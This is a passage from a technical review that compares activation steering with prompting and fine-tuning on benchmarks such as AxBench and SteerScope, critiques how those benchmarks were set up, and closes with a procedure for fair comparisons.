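The table gives the average overall scores. Wu and colleagues introduced the ReFT-r1 method with the benchmark. It trains a single steering vector to make the example answers more likely and, at the same time, to detect the concept.

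| Method | 2B model | 9B model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

Full fine-tuning scored 0.676, but it was tested with only 20 concepts on the smaller model, so that score shouldn't be ranked with the others. Prompting scored slightly higher on that model, at 0.71, but with so few concepts the difference could easily be chance.

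Chance matters much less for the other methods. Scores between 0 and 2 can't have a standard deviation above 1, so the average over 500 concepts has a standard error of at most about 0.045, far smaller than the prompt's lead of 0.35 over ReFT-r1. The prompt's lead over LoReFT is also real, but it comes entirely from the larger model, because the two methods tied on the smaller one.

Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning and conclude that prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. But LoReFT edits activations, so a reader could equally say that a trained form of steering came second. Wehner and colleagues also had trouble drawing the line between steering and fine-tuning in their survey. The easily computed vectors that most early papers proposed did badly however LoReFT is classified. One of them, difference-in-means, scored about a quarter as much as prompting, even though it was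 among the best methods in AxBench's other test, detecting whether a text contains a concept.

### Was AxBench fair to steering?

Prompting beat steering even though the test allowed steering more attempts. The test offered 14 coefficients to choose from for each vector and concept, while the prompt had no strength to adjust.

A stronger objection is that Wu and colleagues did not search for the layer where each method works best, but used layers for which good SAEs already existed. The choice of layer affected the scores on their public leaderboard. On the 9B model, difference-in-means scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. Taking the better layer on each model would raise the average for difference-in-means from 0.24 to 0.31 and for ReFT-r1 from 0.54 to 0.63. The prompt scored 0.89 on the same two settings, so a better choice between these layers would not close the gap. This correction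 is rough because each layer has its own list of concepts, and a full search might find still better layers.

AxBench's concepts help some methods more than others. Every concept began as the label of an SAE feature, so the SAE always had a feature that supposedly matched, which makes its low score more striking. A partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), argues that better labels and feature selection bring SAEs up to the level of LoRA. The concepts are also narrow topics that fit in a phrase, which favors prompting. A prompt can simply name apple trees, and the judge looks for them using the same description that the prompt's writer received. A steering vector gets that description only indirectly, through example answers. AxBench is therefore strong evidence about inserting topics, but much weaker evidence about changing dispositions, such as making a model less sycophantic or having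 it write in a style that nobody can quite put into words.

Wu and colleagues also tested a method of their own, ReFT-r1, and Wu had led the earlier work on LoReFT. Both methods lost to prompting, so the main result goes against the researchers' interest, which makes it more believable. The ranking among steering methods deserves more caution, because the researchers had more reason to seek good results from their own methods.

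The paper's text and table also give slightly different win rates. ReFT-r1 beats the SAE on 88.0% of concepts in the text but 81.8% in the table, and difference-in-means beats the SAE on 61.6% in the text but 58.7% in the table. The ranking is the same either way, but anyone quoting the win rates should say whether they come from the text or the table.

### Why did LoRA not improve on the larger model?

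The prompt's score rose by half between the 2B and the 9B model, as expected, since larger models usually follow instructions better. LoRA's score fell slightly, although a larger model should also be able to learn more from 72 good answers, and LoReFT improved with the same data. The fall looks more like a problem with LoRA's tuning than a limit of fine-tuning.

Wu and colleagues tuned LoRA by searching a grid of training settings, which is more than most steering papers do. But they searched on only ten concepts and applied the chosen settings to all 500, while they picked each steering vector's coefficient for its own concept. With so few concepts in the search, a mediocre learning rate could also have come out ahead by luck.

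The settings published for SteerScope, which runs LoRA on the same two Gemma models, add to the suspicion. Its LoRA has rank 4 and changes only one set of attention weights in each of four layers. The learning rate is 0.0009 on the 2B model and 0.005 on the 9B model, more than five times higher, although larger models generally need lower learning rates. LoReFT's rate falls from 0.0009 on the 2B model to 0.0004 on the 9B model. With 24 training examples per concept instead of 144, SteerScope's LoRA gained 0.39 over the unsteered model on the 2B model but only 0.09 on the 9B model.

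This doesn't prove that another learning rate would have improved LoRA's score, since nobody seems to have published scores across the full range of learning rates. But it would be unwise to cite 0.615 as the best LoRA can do. This uncertainty doesn't strengthen the case for steering much, because a better-tuned LoRA would push ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means further down the ranking.

### What later methods added to the leaderboard

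Scores of new steering methods soon rose once AxBench gave researchers a fixed benchmark to improve on. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) suspected that earlier vectors had underperformed because of how they were trained. Instruction-following models are usually trained on preferences between answers, whereas the vectors had been trained only to imitate example text.

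RePS trains a steering vector on pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept and one without. Adding the vector should make the first answer more likely than the second, and removing its direction from the activations should do the reverse. BiPO also learned from such pairs but penalised answers for differing too much from the original model's behaviour. RePS drops this penalty because an answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is bound to be unlikely under the original model.

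The researchers also varied the steering strength at random during training, which made training more stable. They did the same for the older training objective before comparing it with the new one. Otherwise, nobody could have told whether the improvement came from the preference pairs or the random strengths.

RePS averages 0.720 on the leaderboard, compared with 0.543 for ReFT-r1. This halves the gap to prompting, from 0.35 to 0.17. At layer 10 of the small model, RePS beats prompting, 0.756 to 0.698.

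HyperSteer trains a second network to read a description of a concept and produce a steering vector for it. It now has the highest average, 0.917, compared with 0.894 for the prompt. But its average covers only the two layer-20 settings, where the prompt averages 0.903. HyperSteer's lead on those settings is 0.014, about as large a difference as chance could produce, so the two are best treated as tied.

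In *On representation steering*, Wu questions whether a steering method that only matches prompting saves enough resources to be worth using. Wu points out that a 100-token prompt takes up only about 2.5% of the memory a model needs to store a context of 4,096 tokens, and a smaller share as the context grows. A vector needs less memory, but the saving is small, and someone has to build, store and maintain the vector.

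### SteerScope adds the side effects

SteerScope, the benchmark introduced in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measures side effects that AxBench leaves out, such as worse mathematics or weaker resistance to jailbreaks. It covers 23 methods: 19 that edit activations, two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning. It uses the same 500 concepts and two Gemma-2 models as AxBench, but with new training answers written by DeepSeek-V3.2.

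One of its 15 metrics measures how clearly the concept appears. Eleven measure side effects, including relevance, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, jailbreaks and needless refusals. The other three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on the training data. The researchers express each side effect as a share of its scale and average all eleven into a composite score. A score of 0.10 means that these eleven metrics got worse by an average of 10% of their range.

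The researchers also included a random control. They shuffled the labels on the training examples and calculated a difference-in-means vector as usual, so the vector had no systematic connection to the concept. Any useful method should clearly beat it.

The next table shows part of the results, for 50 concepts that suit ordinary text. Each figure is the gain over the unsteered model on the AxBench-style overall score. The first figure is for English, and the second is the average over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. PSR combines a learned direction with a gate that adjusts the steering strength at each token. The version shown steers at every layer.

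| Method | 2B, English | 2B, other languages | 9B, English | 9B, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSR, all layers | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.18 | 1.13 |
| Model-written prompt | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Fixed-template prompt | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| RePS | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| HyperSteer | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
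| Difference-in-means | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| SAE | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Random control | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

PSR beat the model-written prompt on this measure for both models and in every column, which fits its inventors' reported success. If the study had ended with this result, it would have been a clear win for steering.

The comparison changes when side effects are counted. At its chosen strength, PSR had a composite score of 0.11 on the smaller model and 0.12 on the larger one. Across all strengths and both models, no activation method expressed the concept more clearly than the model-written prompt without also causing more damage. Stronger steering generally increased both the concept's expression and the damage.

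This finding means only that no steering method beat the prompt on both counts at once. PSR still expressed the concept more clearly than the prompt did, and a developer who cares a great deal about the concept and little about mathematics might reasonably choose it.

An equal-weight average can also hide a serious fault. If relevance falls from 2.0 to 1.5 and nothing else changes, the composite is only 0.25 / 11, or about 0.02. To check whether the weights mattered, the researchers drew a million random sets of them. When they drew evenly from all possible weights, more than 99.8% of draws produced no rival that beat the prompt on both counts. When they concentrated the weight on a few metrics, that figure fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. The conclusion is therefore safe for someone who cares about many side effects, but a little less so if only one or two matter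 to them.

### Where SteerScope may have been unfair

The researchers acknowledge that they chose each method's coefficient on the full set of evaluation data, which "may introduce some optimism". The prompts, LoRA and LoReFT had only one strength, so this choice could only raise the scores of the other steering methods. The effect is probably tiny, because each coefficient's score averages 5,000 answers. By the earlier reasoning about the best of many noisy scores, luck would add only about 0.02 to the best of 14. The main finding doesn't depend on this choice, because it compares every strength.

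SteerScope's use of one coefficient for all 500 concepts probably hurt steering more. AxBench picks a coefficient for each concept, and tuning per concept noticeably raised AxBench scores in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, so a developer who did this might get a better trade-off than any SteerScope shows. But the model-written prompt was a single draft, so it might also have improved with more effort.

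The second decision is which layer to steer. All the single-layer methods steer at layer 20, because three of the newer methods had been built for that layer. It is about halfway through the larger model but more than three quarters of the way through the smaller one. On the AxBench leaderboard, RePS, ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means all scored better at layer 10 of the smaller model than at layer 20. Their weak results on that model may therefore be due as much to the layer as to the methods. PSR at all layers and LoReFT, which edits four layers, avoid this problem, and they were the two activation methods that beat the prompt on the smaller model's overall score.

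The lowest rankings call for the same caution. On the larger model, two recent methods, Spherical Steering and AUSteer, did no better than the random control. Both were designed for other tasks, and SteerScope varied only the strength of each, keeping the rest of its configuration fixed. In a benchmark of 23 methods, some of the steering methods can themselves end up as weak baselines.

### What a better prompt is worth

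SteerScope tests two prompts, which allows a rare direct comparison of prompt quality. One is a fixed template that requires the model to answer with content related to the concept, even if this makes no sense. The other is an instruction that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote separately for each concept, following the same directions as the prompt writer in AxBench.

On the smaller model, the model-written prompt gained 0.84 and the fixed template gained 0.60. That difference of 0.24 is larger than the entire gain from difference-in-means. Four activation methods (PSR at all layers, LoReFT, RePS and FLAS, which learns a path through activation space) beat the fixed template, but only PSR and LoReFT beat the model-written prompt. A paper on RePS or FLAS that used the template as its only prompt could have truthfully reported that its method beat the prompt baseline, even though the model-written prompt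 scored higher.

On the larger model, the gap shrank to 0.04. In a separate SteerScope test with 20 requests per concept, the two prompts scored almost the same, at 1.062 and 1.061, but produced very different answers. The fixed template raised the concept rating by 1.45 points but cut relevance by 0.51, while the model-written prompt raised the concept rating by 1.08 and cut relevance by only 0.04. The larger model evidently followed the fixed template too literally and focused on the concept at the expense of the question.

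This also weakens SteerScope's suggestion that steering remains useful because its adjustable strength allows very strong expression of a concept. On the larger model, at the strengths chosen for this test, the fixed template expressed the concepts more strongly than any activation method, including PSR at 1.41. Developers can also make a prompt more forceful, although they can't adjust it as smoothly as a coefficient.

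### Adding examples to the prompt

Steering can also be added to a prompt. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested how much it contributes when the prompt is already good. They had four models write training texts in 11 languages, including Amharic, Maltese and Sundanese. They then trained a small classifier on these texts and measured how well it recognised the topic or sentiment of texts written by people.

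The researchers tried two kinds of vector. A language vector is the difference between the average activations for one language and those for the other ten languages. A quality vector is the difference between activations for texts written by people and those for the same texts after machine translation into another language and back. They added each vector to a zero-shot prompt and to a few-shot prompt with examples written by people.

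The table shows how many points steering added to the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, compared with the same prompt without steering. The figures are averages over the languages and the three layers that the researchers tested.

| Model | Quality vector, zero-shot | Quality vector, few-shot | Language vector, zero-shot | Language vector, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
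| Llama-3.1 8B | 3.1 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 3.8 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Across all four models, including examples in the prompt cut the gain from quality vectors by about 30% and the gain from language vectors by about 25%. Cegin and colleagues call this a saturation effect, meaning that the examples have already moved the model towards natural writing, so the vector can add less. Testing only the zero-shot prompt would have overstated what steering adds for someone who already uses examples.

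The gains shrank but did not disappear, and for quality vectors they shrank only on the two smaller models. On the 27- and 70-billion-parameter models, the quality vector added about as much to the few-shot prompt as to the zero-shot one. This is some of the better evidence that a vector can contribute something a good prompt does not.

The comparison would be stronger with an equal search for the unsteered prompt. For each layer, task and language, the researchers generated data at four steering strengths and kept the strength that did best on validation data. Each strength produces a new dataset, so if the unsteered prompt had only one, part of the two-point gain may come from choosing the best of four. Generating four datasets with the unsteered prompt and keeping the best would show whether it does.

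Cegin and colleagues also checked how much the choice of steering strength contributed to their results. When they used one strength per model and layer for all languages, early-layer quality steering improved 80% of the zero-shot cases instead of 98%. With few-shot prompts, the share of improved cases fell by 25 to 30 percentage points.

### How far do results on Gemma-2 carry?

AxBench and SteerScope both use two small models from one family released in 2024. This hardly matters for judging the older literature, because most of the disputed papers used models of similar size and age, or older ones. If steering had a large general advantage over competent prompts on such models, these tests should have shown it.

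Current models are much more capable, and it is hard to predict whether prompting's lead would be larger or smaller on them. In AxBench, prompting improved greatly from the 2B to the 9B model while difference-in-means stayed at 0.24. Prompting would lead by even more today if that trend continued, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the models differ in more than their ability to follow instructions. The newer methods also improved with size, with RePS rising from 0.606 to 0.892 at layer 20. Wu, Yu and colleagues extended the comparison to Gemma-3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, using 100 concepts. RePS again did better than the earlier training methods and narrowed the gap with prompting, but prompting still led.

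Prompting may also be close to its ceiling on this kind of task. The model-written prompt barely reduced the relevance or fluency of the 9B model's answers, and a current model could probably mention apple trees in any answer easily. A test can no longer rank the best methods once they all pass it, so comparisons on newer models will need to use harder concepts or measure side effects and cost instead.

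These benchmarks also do not cover cases where a model is unlikely to follow the instruction. Mentioning a topic is harmless, and an instruction-following model does it when asked. A developer may instead want to suppress a behaviour that the user's prompt is designed to elicit. The developer's instruction then conflicts with the user's, and a high score for inserting topics gives little indication of which one the model will follow.

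## When steering is tuned better, or prompting loses

Some defenders of steering argue that AxBench put it at a disadvantage, especially when it used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), by choosing features and strengths badly. Others have built new steering methods and report that these beat prompting. Poor feature selection does explain part of the SAEs' low scores, but prompting still scores higher when the features are chosen better. The new methods do beat prompting in some comparisons, but several of those used a one-line prompt.

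### Choosing better SAE features

An SAE feature can respond to a concept in a text without making the model write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which detect patterns in what the model reads, from output features, which change what it writes. One input feature in the paper responded to the word "primary". Steering with it did nothing useful at moderate strength, and at high strength the model kept repeating "school".

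To find output features, the researchers list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction favours most. They then amplify the feature while the model continues the phrase "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the top-ranked of those tokens becomes. If the probability of "hair" as the next word rises from almost 0 to 0.8, the feature's output score is about 0.8.

The table shows what happened on AxBench's larger model, Gemma-2 9B, when they dropped features with low output scores.

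| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, from AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Model-written prompt, from AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

In Arad and colleagues' experiments, the filter alone multiplied the SAE score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. They describe a two- to threefold improvement from filtering, but their SAE scores were higher than AxBench's even without the filter, so something else in their set-up must also have helped.

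The filter also changes which concepts the SAE is tested on, because every AxBench concept comes with its own SAE feature and dropping a feature drops its concept from the average. The LoRA and prompt scores still cover all 500 concepts, including those on which the SAE would have failed. In a broader sample of features from all layers, a much looser threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of them.

### Labels from Stack Exchange

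In *Steering LLMs?*, Mikkel Godsk Jørgensen and Lars Kai Hansen replaced the labels as well as the features. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured how often it was active in each post and how well this predicted the tags. Their matching score penalises false alarms heavily. For a tag that appears on 1% of posts, a post that wrongly triggers the feature counts against it about ten times as much as a tagged post that the feature misses. The highest-scoring features are therefore active almost only on their topic.

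They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with low output scores, then kept the 50 best-matching feature-tag pairs in each forum. They steered Gemma-2 9B with each pair at 20 strengths on 20 requests. They chose the strength by repeated cross-validation, picking the best value on three quarters of the requests, scoring it on the remaining quarter, and repeating this with many different splits. They developed the procedure on seven forums and one layer, and it also worked on the other forums and a second layer.

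On several forums, steering scored close to the roughly 0.6 that AxBench reported for LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen conclude that AxBench understated what SAEs can do, but they report that steering still trailed prompting.

The comparison with LoRA is weak because LoRA was not trained on the Stack Exchange topics. Its score comes from AxBench, whose concepts look harder. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, which reuses 50 of them, lists concepts about prepositions, punctuation marks and "the word what" alongside fishing and dog training. The model-written prompt also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the original labels, and LoRA might have improved too. Only the prompt was tested on the same topics as the SAE, and it scored higher than the SAE.

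Keeping the 50 best matches per forum makes the SAE look even better. If a fifth of all features steered well, with a score of 0.6, and the rest scored 0.06, the average over all features would be about 0.17, close to AxBench's result for this model. Testing only the good fifth would raise the average to 0.6 without improving the method. The result is useful to someone who wants the model to talk about baseball and finds a matching feature, but much less useful to someone whose concept is not on the list.

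Easier labels explain only part of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested their selected features under the original labels, and the features still steered better than randomly chosen ones. AxBench's SAE score is therefore a fair estimate for features chosen by their automatic labels, but too low for carefully chosen features. It is unclear how far this applies to other models, because Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer an eight-billion-parameter Llama model well with a different set of SAEs.

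### Did AxBench use one strength for everything?

The AxBench paper describes choosing a steering strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench chose one strength for all features, which would have badly hurt its SAE scores because features need different strengths. The AxBench paper's account is more credible because it is first-hand.

A control experiment by Jørgensen and Hansen supports this. They ran their own evaluation on 100 random features with the original labels, and the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's. If a shared steering strength had been lowering the SAEs' scores, these scores should have been clearly higher. AxBench's choice of strength was still noisy, because it relied on five requests per concept, rated on a three-point scale. The complaint about a shared strength fits SteerScope better, which used one coefficient for all 500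 concepts.

Heavy tuning for a single concept has not brought steering level with prompting either. In 2024, Anthropic briefly released Golden Gate Claude, a model steered with an SAE feature to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge constantly. A later replication steered Llama 3.1 8B towards the Eiffel Tower. After a sweep over steering strengths, the model averaged 0.44 on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2, against 1.67 for a short, untuned handwritten instruction. Holding the feature at a fixed level and penalising repeated words both helped, but steering eight features at once added little, and the prompt still scored higher. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found no steady improvement from adding features with any of the selection methods it tested.

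### Suppressing a concept

Prompting has a clearer weakness when the user wants something that the developer has forbidden. Wu and colleagues tested this case with RePS, their steering method trained on pairs of answers. To suppress a concept, RePS removes the part of the activation that points along its vector:

h′ = h − (max(0, h · v) / |v|²) v

For the cheerful vector from the first section, v = (3, 1), and an activation h = (4, 3), h · v is 15 and |v|² is 10. The method subtracts 15/10 = 1.5 times v from h, leaving (−0.5, 1.5), which has no component along v. If the activation already points away from the concept, the method doesn't change it.

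On the Gemma-2 models, RePS suppressed concepts about as well as the same kinds of edits trained only to imitate example text, and on the larger Gemma-3 models it suppressed them better. These results compare two ways of training an edit, so they do not show that RePS suppresses a concept better than a text instruction does. However, Wu and colleagues report that RePS held up against jailbreaks (messages written to get around a model's restrictions) that defeated the text instructions.

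There is good reason to expect this, because a user can contradict an instruction by writing more text, while a vector acts on every answer whatever the user writes. But when the defence is a vector, there is no instruction to override, so a demanding test would also let attackers adapt to the vector. Developers also have other defences that users can't contradict, such as a filter that checks each answer for the forbidden concept. The result is good evidence that steering can be more robust than a prompt, but it doesn't show that steering is the best defence available.

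### Copying what a prompt does

In SteerScope's tests, PSR was the method that beat the model-written prompt on the main score, but it did more damage elsewhere. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) introduced PSR in *Steer Like the LLM*. They first measured how a prompt changes a model's activations by running the model on the same answer with and without the steering instruction and taking the difference. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens, often at sentence boundaries or where the answer could have gone another way, and barely at others. An ordinary steering vector, by contrast, pushes every token equally.

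PSR therefore calculates a strength for each token:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

The model learns w, b and v for each behaviour, and α still sets the overall strength. In the version that did best on personality traits, training makes the steered activations resemble those the prompt produced. Heyman and Vandeputte train only on answers where an LLM judge rated the prompt as having worked.

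The comparison covered three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The table shows how strongly the answers expressed each trait, from 0 to 100, when each steering method was set to produce answers as coherent as those from prompting.

| Method | Llama-3.2 3B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
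| Trained vector, same strength for every token, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Difference-in-means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |

PSR beat the prompt on all three models, by 12 points on Qwen but only about one point on the two Llama models. Steering at every layer seems to matter more than varying the strength by token, since a trained vector with the same strength for every token did nearly as well as PSR on Qwen and better on the smallest model. Difference-in-means scored less than half as much as the prompt on every model.

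The prompts were drawn from five instructions per trait, written by an automated pipeline from earlier work, and the paper describes no search for better ones. Heyman and Vandeputte chose PSR's training settings on two other traits, which is good practice. They chose its strength on the test questions, but did so to match coherence rather than maximise the trait score, so this probably inflated the result very little. PSR gained a bigger advantage from learning only from the prompt's successes. They could have used the same judge to pick the best of the five instructions for Qwen, where the prompt often fell short. The trait experiment also has no fine-tuned model, though fine-tuning on the same successful answers would have been another natural baseline.

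In a second experiment, Heyman and Vandeputte fixed the steering strength α at 1 and tested on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as writing in a given language or avoiding commas. The all-layer version that did best on the traits lost to the prompt on all four models. An all-layer version trained to reproduce the prompted answers, without having to match the activations, beat the prompt by 1.9 points on one model and lost on the other three. Some of the instructions need a number, such as "Include two sections", which a single vector for the whole instruction type can't supply. With those instructions excluded, this version beat the prompt on three of the four models.

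Combining the two methods worked much better. The table shows the percentage of instructions followed with the prompt alone and with single-layer PSR added.

| Model | Prompt | Prompt and PSR |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 72.5 | 89.8 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 66.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 85.7 | 93.1 |

The combination didn't have its usual tuning advantage, because the steering strength was fixed. Coherence fell by six points on Mistral and by less on the other models. For someone who can use both methods, the combination's results are more convincing evidence for steering than its narrow wins over prompting.

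Heyman and Vandeputte also report that PSR outscored prompting on AxBench, by 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller model and 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger one. PSR's answers expressed the concepts more clearly than the prompted answers but were less relevant to the request, especially on the smaller model. PSR was also trained on AxBench's example answers, which the prompt does not use. Including a few of those answers in the prompt as examples would make the comparison more even.

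### Beating a one-line prompt

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* claims the widest set of wins over prompting. Its method, CCS, is meant to remove accidental content from a steering vector. For example, if the cheerful examples used to build a difference-in-means vector are mostly about holidays, the vector will also push the model towards holidays. CCS compares the target concept with many others, finds directions along which the target varies more than the others do, and keeps only the part of the vector that lies in those directions.

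The researchers tested three models on truthfulness, five personality traits, emotions and 50 AxBench concepts. With every model, CCS beat prompting on the first three tests and lost to it on AxBench. The table gives nine of the 12 combinations of model and test. "Shared settings" means the two numbers controlling how CCS filters the vector were the same for every concept.

| Test | Model | Prompt | CCS, shared settings | CCS, tuned per concept |
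|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1 8B | 58.7 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemma-2 9B | 71.9 | 89.3 | 92.2 |
| Personality | Llama-3.1 8B | 75.2 | 80.1 | 83.1 |
| Personality | Qwen3 8B | 85.8 | 84.2 | 86.3 |
| Personality | Gemma-2 9B | 70.4 | 76.5 | 82.4 |
| Emotion | Qwen3 8B | 66.3 | 77.2 | 80.1 |
| Emotion | Gemma-2 9B | 76.7 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| AxBench | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
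| AxBench | Gemma-2 9B | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Most of the wins remain with the shared settings, so tuning the filter for each concept can't explain them. The exception is personality on Qwen, where a half-point lead becomes a 1.6-point loss. With the same settings, CCS also beat every other steering method in 10 of the 12 combinations. It lost the other two, both on personality, to a method that shifts activations across several layers and to plain difference-in-means.

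The settings were mostly fixed, but the researchers still chose the steering strength by its score. For personality and emotion, they chose it separately for each trait, without cross-validation. Choosing among 11 strengths, with at least 55 test prompts per trait, could easily account for half a point but hardly for a ten-point lead.

The prompt is a more serious problem. It was a short instruction of the form "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses", and the paper describes no search over wordings. This instruction suits AxBench, where the task is to mention a topic and the prompt won, but it is less suited to obtaining true answers. On Gemma, it lowered the TruthfulQA score to 71.9, from 79.5 without any instruction. A comparison with a prompt that lowers the score is weak evidence of how well prompting can work. In the paper that introduced ITI, a prompt with worked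 examples beat steering on the same benchmark, but CCS was not compared with one.

Because the TruthfulQA score also rewards informative answers, a model can raise its score by refusing less. When asked who collects baby teeth from under a pillow, the unsteered Qwen model replied "I have no comment". With CCS, it explained that the tooth fairy is a myth. One printed example isn't enough to tell how much of the gain came from such cases, but an instruction to answer every question would be an obvious prompt to try.

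The personality and emotion results are harder to dismiss. The one-line prompt clearly worked, raising the emotion score on Gemma from 23.2 to 76.7, but CCS still beat it by about 12 points with shared settings. It is unknown whether a fuller prompt, such as one that describes how an angry narrator chooses words or includes a sample paragraph, would close the gap. The study's human raters did not compare CCS with prompting, only with other steering methods and the unsteered model.

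CCS may also hold up better in long conversations. The researchers ran 30 conversations of 20 turns with Qwen and counted replies that contained the concept and were reasonably fluent. Between the first and last three turns, the share fell from 93% to 80% with CCS and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. It fell with CCS because replies became less fluent, and with the prompt because they mentioned the concept less often. Each percentage is based on about 90 replies, so the final gap of nine points could be due to chance. The judge also stopped rating relevance after the first turn, so a steered reply that ignored the user's question could still count as a success. A developer who noticed the prompt's effect weakening could also repeat the prompt before each message.

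### Is prompting an unfair rival?

Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions. Prompting benefits from that extensive training, while an SAE learns only to reconstruct activations, not to change behaviour.

This hardly matters to someone choosing a method, because the developer has already paid for the training and anyone who downloads the model gets the benefit for free. If a sentence of instructions works better than a vector, the user is better off writing the sentence. Jørgensen and Hansen largely accept this. They grant that prompting's lead matters for most practical applications, and they describe feature steering as "controlled damage", which makes it less useful in a finished product.

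The objection is stronger when the aim is to understand the model. Suppose that amplifying a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball in answers on other subjects. This is evidence that the feature helps cause the model to write about baseball, even if asking for baseball works twice as well. The useful comparison is with a random feature, or with the same feature under a wrong label. Jørgensen and Hansen found that their labels, which came only from what activated each feature, usually also described what the feature made the model write. Researchers can learn something about the SAE from this result that they would not learn by comparing steering with prompting.

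The prompt's score is informative even here, because a prompt can influence an answer only by changing the model's activations. If the prompt succeeds, some change to the activations produces the behaviour, and a vector that does much worse has missed part of that change. PSR applies this by learning from the activation changes that successful prompts make. Its persona vectors also benefit from the model's instruction training, because they are derived from answers the same model gave when following instructions.

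## How to run and report a fair comparison

Researchers who choose the concepts, measures and budgets before seeing any scores can't later adjust them, even unknowingly, to favour one method.

### The procedure

1. State the problem and the tools each method may use. A developer with 40 examples and one afternoon has a different problem from one who wants the highest possible score, and, as Greenblatt argued, the right baseline depends on the problem.
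2. Fix the concepts, models and measures before seeing results. Otherwise a team can drop a concept because steering failed on it. The measures should meet the four criteria of Pres and colleagues and include side effects.
3. Give every method the same data. If a vector comes from 72 example answers, the prompt writer should see those answers too, and may put some of them in the prompt.
4. Set a search budget for each method and write it down, because a larger search finds better settings whatever the method.
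5. Choose every setting on development data. This includes the prompt's wording and LoRA's learning rate as well as the layer and coefficient.
6. Freeze the settings and score them once on a held-out set. A second attempt after a bad score turns the held-out set into more development data.
7. Report every concept, so that readers can see where each method fails.

A fair comparison also uses the same model for every method. *What Can We Actually Steer?* prompted GPT-4 but steered and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference in scores could come from the models instead of the methods.

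A limit on answer length can distort a result even when it is the same for every method. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran three automatic prompt optimisers with every answer capped at 200 tokens. On a question-answering test, the new prompts raised accuracy by 21 to 34 points but seemed to make citations worse by 11 to 42 points. Most of this apparent decline came from the cap, because the new prompts made the model reason before answering and many responses ran out of tokens before they reached an answer. These failures disappeared with a cap of 1,024 tokens.

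Choosing settings on separate data can change which method wins. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports two scores for the steering method RePS on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. With each concept's coefficient chosen on half of the test requests and scored on the other half, RePS averaged 0.947 and lost to a prompt, which scored 1.060. With the coefficient chosen and scored on the same requests, RePS averaged 1.138 and appeared to win. The higher figure is not a fair score, although some of the extra 0.19 may reflect better coefficients, since they were chosen using twice as many requests.

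In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) followed much of this procedure for CAA on four models and seven behaviours. Raj built the vectors on one set of questions, chose the layer and coefficient on a second, and tested those settings on a third without changing them after a failure. The search included a coefficient of zero, so Raj could choose not to steer if that worked best. The gains carried over well to the held-out questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945.

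### Three meanings of an equal budget

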